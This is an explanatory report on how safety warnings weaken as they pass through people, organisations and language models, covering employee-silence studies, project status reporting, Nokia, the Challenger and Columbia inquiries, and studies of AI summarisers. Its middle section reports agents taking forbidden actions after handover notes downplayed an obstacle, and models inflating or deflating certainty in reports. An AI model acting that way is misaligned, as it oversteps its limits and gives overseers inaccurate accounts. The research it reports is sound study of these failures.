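Even when everyone learns about an event, they may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped checks under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, ran into a problem and survived by luck, or ran into the same problem and failed. People judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and much more favourably than the one whose mission had failed.

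In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended without damage were more willing to take the risk.

The earlier safe trips changed how risky the drive felt. They should not have changed anyone's estimate of the danger, because Dillon and Tinsley gave participants the probability of damage. If nobody had known how dangerous the weather was, some of this reaction could have been reasonable, since each safe trip would have been a little evidence that it was less dangerous than feared. A person who regards an event as a success has no reason to mention it to another team, so the signal is lost when that person interprets the event, before anybody has to find the courage to pass it on.

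### Language models as summarisers

A language model that condenses a test report takes the place of one person in the chain, and it can change the message even though it has no career to protect. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it left out which or how many people a finding applied to, used the present tense where a narrower claim would use the past, or recommended an action. In one trial, for example, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as effective and safe for such patients.

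Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarise them, the number rose to 89 for LLaMA 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek and 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries by experts. Those experts were writing for other doctors, so the models might have compared better with a press office.

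Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse, and they recommend Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This recommendation is less well supported than it sounds, because the number of generalised conclusions rose from 19 with Claude 2 to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, and its summaries did differ significantly from the originals.

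Some of the changes are harmless, since few doctors would be misled by "reduces" in place of "reduced". Such changes could matter more in a safety report. If "the safeguard blocked all 400 attempts" becomes "the safeguard blocks such attempts", a test result turns into a claim about future attempts, and the reader can no longer see how many attempts it is based on.

A summary can also keep a claim's scope but change how certain it sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite single sentences and checked whether the new version expressed more or less certainty than the original. The table gives their results for turning a scientific finding into a news sentence and for paraphrasing a sentence from a radiology report. Each pair of rows compares a small model with a larger one from the same developer.

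| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23% | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Larger models were more faithful in some cases. Claude Opus 4.7 inflated far fewer news sentences than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. The radiology results are probably the better guide to how models would handle a tester's note, because a radiology report also describes one particular case. Every model in the table erred mostly towards certainty on the radiology reports, and the larger ones were not consistently more faithful.

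When a model makes a report sound more certain, it can strengthen a warning or remove it. If a tester writes that an odd run "may be a real fault" and the model writes that it is one, the company gets an early warning or a false alarm. But the warning is lost if the model drops "probably" from "probably a logging error". Belem and colleagues measured how certain the text sounded, so their figures can't show which happens more often.

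The percentages are also less precise than they look. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, did the judging. It matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator did, but the annotators agreed only weakly with one another about which sentence sounded surer. Asking models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the level of certainty cut the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 51% to 40%. The remaining errors made claims sound more certain about as often as less certain.

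A still newer group of models can err the other way. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra added caveats that had no basis in the text. Its versions had 1.3 such caveats per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's versions. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6-astra also withdrew about 8% of the authors' claims. When asked only to polish the text, it added no more caveats than the authors had used.

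Two doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. The model was often right to withdraw claims, since most of those it withdrew had been overstated, but most of the caveats it added were redundant. Redundant caveats can do harm in a safety report. If every line warns that the results "do not by themselves establish" something, an executive has no reason to stop at the line about missing logs. Liao and colleagues also found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to text with the caveats, while human readers in a small study found it harder to read. A company that uses one model to write its reports and another to check them could therefore end up with more caveats than its executives can use.

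How well a model preserves the certainty expressed in a text depends in large part on the request, so newer models are not simply better or worse at it. The same model can leave the certainty unchanged when asked to polish a text and change it a great deal when the request suggests that criticism will follow.

### Chains of language models

Some of these errors accumulate with repeated rewriting. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round, but the share of radiology sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested repeated translation, found that mixing models or languages within a chain often increased the distortion.

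Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 relays of Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each relay, the model had to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran each chain 100 times. They tracked 26 details in one text, a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries. On average, about nine details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 relays. The name of the city always survived, but hedged phrases, such as a remark that costs were "likely to increase", had a half-life of one relay.

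Ghafouri and Ferrara counted hedges and quotations separately and found that they were among the first items to disappear. In the triclosan chains, no category of information was significantly more likely to disappear than another, but those categories were topics, such as side effects and personal anecdotes.

Relaying made tentative texts sound surer, but it also made confident texts sound less sure. In a second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely sure. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and after 100 relays they all scored near 4.4. A reader of the final versions could hardly tell a guess from an established fact, which is a serious problem for someone deciding which of two warnings to investigate first.

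Urgency changed differently when a language model relayed messages than when people did. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed social media posts about changing jobs, written in different moods. After 100 relays, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious. When the model then rewrote them for a human reader, only 27% did, and more than half read as hopeful. The same may not happen to a tester's worried note, because this was one model and a post about moving to a new city is very different from a hazard report. If it did, the worry could disappear at the last step, in the version the executive reads. A company could easily test this on its own reports.

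Uncertainty absorption between programs also makes later checks less useful. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a model that has to verify an answer but receives only the polished text, without the doubts that should have prompted a closer look.

A message can lose its force even when all its facts are passed on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines handovers between AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks. In one example, a reviewing agent notes that a document needs security approval before it leaves the company, and that the approval is missing. The handover note calls the approval a formality, which a check for missing facts would not catch. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

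Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes, and the reviewer had correctly spotted the obstacle in all of them. When the next agent received the original description of the obstacle unchanged, it never took the forbidden action. When the note described the problem as someone else's to resolve, the agent took the forbidden action 61% of the time. Summarising over several steps weakened or removed the description of the obstacle in 97% of notes, and 32% of those episodes ended in a forbidden action.

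The researchers then tried to repair damaged notes. Restoring the full description of the obstacle cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85% to zero. In a related test, adding an explicit label that the action must stop was enough by itself, while adding only the unmet condition left the rate at 73%. These rates are weak evidence of how often agents would go ahead in real use, because under the standard instructions a mere caveat was no reason to stop. The comparison between repairs is more informative. Unlike "cause unknown", the note "do not launch until someone has found the cause" tells the next reader what to do about the doubt.

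Another remedy was to leave the notes as they were and instruct the agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to under 2%, but 95% of the notes were still defective, so a company that looked only at outcomes would have concluded that its handovers were fine.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of the people in these experiments were strangers to one another and took part for about an hour, with no promotion at risk and no manager to please. Rosen and Tesser's students still held back bad news, which suggests that reluctance could be stronger at work, but the experiment didn't measure how much stronger. Professional duty might also make people at work more willing to report bad news, since some of them, such as testers, are employed to find problems.

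Colleagues also have a shared history. A team lead may know that one tester reports everything and another complains only when something is badly wrong, and can interpret the same words differently depending on who wrote them. Strangers in a chain experiment cannot do this, so these experiments may exaggerate how much meaning is lost. But shared history can also cause a lead to miss a signal, if they have stopped listening to the tester who reports everything.

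The biggest difference between these experiments and a company may be that people in a company can check with the original source. An executive who reads "no blocking issues" can phone the tester. People in the triclosan chains could question the person speaking to them but could not go back to the first speaker, and the writers in Jagiello and Hills's chains could not question anyone. Gemini had only the previous text and the same instruction each time. None of these experiments measured how often people check with the source, or whether they would think to do so when the summary gives them no reason to.

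The starting material also differed from a weak safety signal. Media articles on nuclear power and triclosan describe dangers that already have names, and each chain began with someone who had been asked to pass the information on. A tester with three unexplained runs must first decide whether there is anything to pass on.

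## Surveys and interviews: who holds back bad news, and why

Researchers have asked employees about keeping quiet about problems at work, to find out how much bosses, colleagues and careers affect what people report. Most admit to it, and fear of punishment is only one of the reasons they give.

### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it important. About 20 said they were generally comfortable speaking up, but only six of the 40 had never felt unable to, so roughly 14 or more of the comfortable group had also held something back.

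They most often avoided raising the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). People who could speak up about only some issues could usually discuss a particular task but not the organisation in general. A tester in this position might mention an odd result but not that the schedule leaves no time to investigate it.

The employees gave these reasons for keeping quiet, and most gave more than one:

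| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Lack of experience or seniority | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that it would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |
| A poor relationship with the supervisor | 20% |

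Each person accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the order of the reasons means little. The fact that so much of the fear was about other people's opinions is more informative. The employees expected to lose trust, then cooperation, and eventually the ability to do their jobs if they were labelled negatively. One research engineer kept quiet to avoid offending a partner who gave him access to a lot of information. A tester who depends on another team for logs has a similar reason to stay on good terms with it.

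Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet from other people's experiences. One woman did not try to raise an issue because she knew a colleague had complained to the boss and got nowhere. A manager who reacts badly to one report may therefore prevent several others without knowing it.

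The 85% is not a reliable estimate for workers in general. The employees were part-time business students who volunteered for a study of speaking up, and people with a story to tell may have been more likely to volunteer. They were also fairly young and described events from memory. Milliken and colleagues suspect that any wish to look good would have led the students to under-report silence, since business students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

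A more serious gap for anyone studying weak signals is that the interviewers asked about issues that concerned people, and the employees mostly described problems they were sure about. The interviews would have missed cases where someone noticed something odd, decided it was probably nothing and forgot about it. The table does not include doubt about one's own evidence, and the closest reason listed is lack of experience.

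Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, come closer to this kind of silence. They studied beliefs that employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, first through interviews at a large corporation and then through surveys. These beliefs were widespread, and they helped to predict who stayed silent even after allowing for other known causes. The blog From the pages lists five of them in *Implicit voice theories* (2012), which amount to the following:

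- The boss identifies with the thing you want to criticise and will take it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak up.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

The second rule excludes weak signals almost by definition. A tester who follows it will not report three odd runs until the cause is clear, and by then the signal is no longer weak. Under the third rule, the tester can report the signal only through a team lead, who may be too busy to read it.

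People who follow these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that speaking up can seem "wrong or out of place". If a company asks its staff whether they are afraid to raise concerns, people who would never raise one could still answer no.

The results of these surveys also depend on who answers the questions. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) tested the same rules and found most of the expected effects when employees rated how much they spoke up, but few when their supervisors rated them. Employees who are unhappy with their workplace may answer every question negatively, which would make the rules look more powerful than they are. Supervisors are poor judges too, because they can't know about concerns that employees never raised.

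### Status reports on software projects

Software projects are useful for studying how people report bad news, because managers have to report on them regularly and the project's true state usually becomes clear eventually. HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, opened on 1 October 2013 and barely worked. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, outside consultants had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Lawmakers complained that in September Congress was still hearing that the project was on track.

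Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) estimated how common misleading reports are. According to *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), they put the share of biased reports on high-risk projects at 60%. Reports that were too rosy outnumbered those that were too gloomy by two to one, which means about 40% of all reports were too optimistic. The estimate came from a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, not from comparing real reports with the actual state of the projects.

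If the figures are roughly right, an executive who assumes that everything is a little worse than it sounds will read some reports more accurately but be misled even more by the pessimistic fifth. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the receiver knows which way the sender leans and allows for it.

Three of Keil's co-authors, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith, surveyed project managers on a larger scale in 2009. They found that optimistic bias lowered the quality of reporting. They also found that how much managers misreported depended on how much power the executive receiving the reports had, how well that executive communicated, and whether the manager trusted them. Training project managers to be more honest would not change any of these three factors.

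Checking reports does not always prevent misreporting. Keil and colleagues studied nine projects in one American state, where an independent board reviewed large IT projects and could cut off their funding. They interviewed 95 people and found misreporting on eight of the nine projects.

Few of the managers lied outright. One supervisor knew that staff could not finish their training by the deadline, and the monthly report contained the figures that showed this, but he did not mark it as a risk. On another project, releases came out on schedule because managers had quietly removed some promised functions. A third team reported its project as complete with 31 days of work left, after moving that work into later phases too small for the board to review.

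The managers thought the reviews were unfair and did nothing to help their projects. The board questioned them in public meetings, and one manager said this made staff want to hide things. When the auditors found gaps in the reports, they blamed incompetence or deceit and asked more questions, which made the managers even more guarded. In one meeting, an auditor asked for a schedule showing which counties would get the new system next. The project team had chosen the counties but had not set dates, so the project manager said no. The head of the agency soon heard that the project had no schedule at all.

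Scrutiny is probably not entirely to blame for biased reporting. When a project is in trouble, its managers have more to hide and its auditors have more to ask about, so concealment and scrutiny would rise together even if neither caused the other. On one project, the threat of an external audit at the agency's expense led to better reports, and the auditors eventually eased off. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals working on government systems, links bias to projects that are large, important and have too few controls, which suggests that scrutiny may reduce bias.

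These results are compatible if the kind of control matters. On the only project in the state with no misreporting, staff had spent time with the auditors and agreed what the reports should contain. One project is weak evidence, but the idea is easy to try. An AI company's safety advisory group could tell testers in advance which doubts it wants to hear about and what it will do with them. If it responds to each doubt with many more questions and a delay, testers will learn to report fewer doubts.

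### Fear on both sides at Nokia

In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) studied how Nokia, then the world's dominant phone maker, lost the smartphone market between 2005 and 2010. They found that top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders, while middle managers were mainly afraid of people inside the company. Top managers pushed for faster results without explaining how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers held back bad news about the technology, and their superiors came to overestimate what Nokia could do.

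Most research on silence looks at the person who keeps quiet. At Nokia, top managers were frightened too, which affected what they asked for and were ready to believe. The Innovation Show's *Who Killed Nokia*, a podcast interview with Vuori and Huy, describes leaders who punished dissent and hid their emotions behind talk of technology and finance. An executive under pressure from investors at a company racing to release an AI model might well do the same.

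However, the interviews took place after Nokia had lost, and a manager may find it easier to say that everyone was afraid than to admit a poor decision. Like McEntire's case studies, the research also lacks a comparison group of successful companies.

They later studied Nokia's recovery, using 120 interviews about 2007 to 2013. According to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), the board enforced new rules for how it and the top managers talked to each other. The board also had the managers generate many strategic options instead of developing a single plan, and nudged them to look at data that conflicted with their gut feelings. Having several options may make criticism easier, because someone who finds fault with one is not attacking the boss's only plan.

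### People who build AI systems

Early research on AI teams is mostly of historical interest because it predates today's models and mainly covers ordinary commercial products, but it does show that information can get lost even when nobody is afraid to share it. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people about hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could fail. A systems engineer complained that other engineers might not give a safety team all the details because they did not think the team was "technical enough". Another participant said a designer on the team did not usually take part in hazard discussions because his job title did not include AI.

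Each of these is one person's account, but they describe senders who held back information because they thought the recipient could not use it, a reason missing from Milliken's table. This belief can easily become self-fulfilling, because a safety team that never sees the details will ask naive questions, and the engineers will take those questions as proof that they were right.

Martelaro and colleagues also heard that some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards, because knowing about a hazard could make them liable for it. One company, by contrast, paid a bonus to employees who reported a potential failure that later occurred. Such a scheme pays nothing to someone whose warning leads colleagues to fix the problem in time.

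The researchers contacted 37 people to get those eight interviews, even though they used personal connections. Two participants wanted to see the questions first so they could get approval to talk. The companies with the strictest rules about discussing risks are therefore probably missing from the study.

Two larger studies from the same period point to different obstacles. Nadia Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), asking how data scientists and software engineers work together. Problems arose when the two groups had to agree on requirements, training data, and how to fit the model into the rest of the product. Poor documentation and unclear processes caused many of these problems, so a greater willingness to speak up would not have helped much.

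For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. The engineers could often say what was wrong but lacked the power to change it, and some could not risk losing their jobs. This finding is more worrying because software engineers are well paid and in demand compared with most workers.

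### The Axios report of November 2026

More recent evidence about the leading AI developers comes from journalism. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

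An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. In the statements Mills quotes, neither company responds to the complaint that executives are out of touch.

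The report shows that some people close to these companies hold this view, but not how common it is. The companies have thousands of employees, and those who talk to a reporter are likely to be more worried than those who don't. "Many employees" is the sources' impression of their colleagues, and people tend to talk most to colleagues who agree with them.

It is also unclear whether anyone was silent. The sources describe a debate inside the companies about whether to release future models or train new ones, so people had raised at least some of the concerns openly. Anthropic's alignment lead, whose job is to make models behave as intended, had publicly quoted an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about development becoming too fast to keep safe. Employees may feel that executives have heard the warnings and will not act on them, or executives may have received a milder version than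 the one their staff discuss among themselves. An anonymous survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking all employees and all executives to rate the same list of risks. If the executives' ratings were much lower, the next step would be to compare what testers wrote with what the executives read.

### Matching the remedy to the reason

Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to stay silent to a calculation of expected costs and benefits. In a simple version, an employee speaks up if

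p × q × B > C,

where p is the probability that the concern is real, q is the probability that speaking up would lead to action if it is, B is the harm this would prevent, and C is the cost of speaking up to the employee and to colleagues. Doubt about the evidence lowers p and a sense of futility lowers q. Fear and loyalty both raise C.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that three odd runs point to a real fault, and a 20% chance that anyone would act on a report of it. Then p × q is 1%, so reporting is worthwhile only if the harm from the fault would be more than 100 times the downside of speaking up. If the company were known for following up 60% of such reports, the harm would have to be only about 33 times the downside. In practice, Milliken and colleagues point out, frightened people may overestimate the downside because they more easily remember things that confirm their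 fear.

People who hold back bad news out of fear need confidentiality, protection from retaliation (some of which the law now provides) and a way to report outside the chain of command, such as an ombudsman. Confidentiality is limited in a small team, though, because if only three people could have seen the logs, the team lead will have a good idea who made the report.

Employees who think speaking up is futile need to see that reports lead to something. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes an experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless was an important cause of silence. A company can reply to each report, even if only to say that it investigated and decided to do nothing. This can conflict with anonymous reporting, the remedy for fear, because anonymous reporters are hard to reply to unless the system allows two-way messages.

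Some people stay silent out of loyalty. One man in Milliken's study did not want to make his predecessor, who was about to retire, look bad. More protection for the man himself would not have changed his mind, but it might have helped if he could have reported the problem without saying whose work it was, or if the predecessor could have reported it first without being blamed.

Doubt is the most important reason people hold back weak signals, and appeals to courage do little to reduce it. Such appeals may not do much about the other reasons either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* describes a consistent pattern in which the more courage people think an act requires, the less often it happens. A tester who is unsure needs a place to report an observation with no known cause, and someone with time to look at it. A confidential hotline could even discourage this tester,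 who may think it is meant for serious wrongdoing and not for three odd runs in 400.

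## What accident inquiries found: Challenger, Columbia and the GM ignition switch

Surveys depend on what employees remember and are willing to admit. After a major accident, investigators can read the memos and charts and question people on both sides of a handover, so they can often work out how people worded a warning at each step and who received it last. In the three cases below, many of the people with doubts spoke up, but the warning weakened or stopped further along.

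### Challenger: damage that became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the problem to 1977, so the incubation period, in Turner's sense, lasted more than eight years.

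A warning about the boosters had to pass through four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol, at Level IV, reported to project managers at Level III. The project managers for the boosters worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Level II was the shuttle programme manager in Texas, and Level I was the associate administrator for space flight at headquarters.

In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close, so the second ring might lose contact. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent upward in January 1978 and January 1979. The commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

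NASA nonetheless put the joint in category 1R, where the R meant it had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal late in ignition. Marshall removed the R in December 1982, but managers there and at Thiokol still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases. Some documents tracking the damage kept the old label long afterwards.

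Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, eroding it by 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the Level I review for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in the laboratory, and managers agreed to keep flying with some erosion on the basis of that margin of about 5%.

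The clearest case of attenuation came a year later. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and soot got past the first ring in two joints of the kind that later failed on Challenger. Thiokol gave Marshall a detailed analysis, noting that low temperature "enhanced probability of blow-by", meaning gas was more likely to get past a ring before it sealed. Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, took an 18-page version to the next review. By the Level I review on 21 February, the analysis had been cut to a single chart. The chart described the risk as acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", which Marshall had officially stopped relying on two years earlier, and did not mention temperature.

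In April 1985 the first ring in another type of joint failed completely. It lost 0.171 inches, but the latest model had predicted a loss of at most 0.070. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone has dealt with the problem, and then waived it for six consecutive flights. NASA's rules required launch constraints to be reported to Level II, but the managers at Levels I and II apparently didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

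In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo asking for the O-ring problem to be closed, although he was on the team still looking for a fix. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

Headquarters officials heard most of the story once, on 19 August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall described every known case of O-ring erosion to them. The commission judged this briefing detailed enough to require a remedy before the next flight. The presenters called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, complained afterwards that nobody had brought these discussions through his office. So the O-ring warning was partly lost on its way up and partly delivered to people who did not act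 on it, as happened with the auditors' warning at Barings.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low 20s Fahrenheit (about −6°C). Thiokol's engineers worried that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to follow the joint as it opened. In a bench test, a ring at 100°F had kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

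Two Marshall managers took part in the first conference call that evening and understood it differently. According to the Rogers Commission, Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed that the decision not to take the matter to Level II was his.

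On the second call, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had pressed hardest about the seals, could not quantify his concern when asked. Another participant pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

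Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. A senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then decided without polling the engineers. Lund later explained that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", the reverse of a normal review, in which the contractor has to show that it is ready. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

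The table shows what had reached each person by the time of the launch.

| Person | Position | What they had heard |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Marshall managers, Level III | Thiokol had advised against launching below 53°F and then reversed itself |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Some people at Thiokol had objected to the cold, but everyone now agreed there was no problem |
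| Arnold Aldrich | Programme manager, Level II | Bad weather might delay the ships that recovered the boosters; nothing about the objection |
| Jesse Moore | Associate administrator, Level I | Nothing about the objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about the objection |

Soon after Thiokol's reversal, Mulloy told Aldrich about the ships by telephone but did not mention the O-rings, because no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints and he considered the matter a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

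The people on the calls also did not make full use of their own data. They compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing the shuttle on a flight. He found that working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

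NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, or one in 57. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been less than one in a million.

Engineers disagreed about the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail. Those at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman suggested that the managers might have wanted to reassure the government that paid for the shuttle, or that they might have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they and their engineers were hardly communicating.

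Feynman also showed how officials treated a warning sign as reassurance. Erosion had reached a third of the depth at which the ring's seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Similarly, if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

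### Did people break the rules or follow them?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan attributed the launch to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of an anomaly as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. On her reading, people mostly followed the rules. Each time the O-rings came back damaged, engineers analysed them, gave a reason for flying again and put it through the proper review. She rejected the common view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains that she thought structural secrecy made the normalisation of deviance worse, because layers of administration kept information apart.

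According to Spaceflight Now, Vaughan later told the board investigating the loss of Columbia that the rings had eroded on seven of nine flights in the year before Challenger, so that erosion became "a routine signal, not a warning sign". Participants in Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments made a similar mistake when they judged a lucky mission almost as favourably as a smooth one.

The Rogers Commission put more weight on pressure and on managers overruling engineers. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol's original contract was worth about $800 million, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor. Mulloy reportedly asked on the night whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. He said the remark was taken out of context, but agreed that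 the proposed temperature limit might have meant waiting that long.

Vaughan's account better explains the years of flight reviews, since pressure on a single night cannot explain why managers had already accepted erosion by early 1984. The override account is better for the last evening, because nobody there normalised Thiokol's first recommendation. Until Thiokol withdrew it, everyone understood it as a reason not to fly. The launch constraint is also an exception to the claim that people followed the rules, since it should have gone to Level II but did not.

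The two accounts call for different remedies. If managers overrode their engineers, the engineers needed a way to reach Level II directly. If the whole organisation had come to see erosion as normal, the engineers might not have used that route, and NASA would have done better to write down before the first flight how much damage would ground the shuttle.

### Columbia: a request nobody could trace

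On 16 January 2003, a 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing. Staff first noticed the strike the next day, when they reviewed the launch photographs (NASA, 2011). The foam had made a hole in the wing, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history of foam loss much like that of the O-rings. The original design rules forbade the shuttle's external tank to shed debris, but cameras recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Engineers and managers came to treat the foam loss as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of repair between flights. After one strike in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said it was not a safety issue, and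 each closed its own file.

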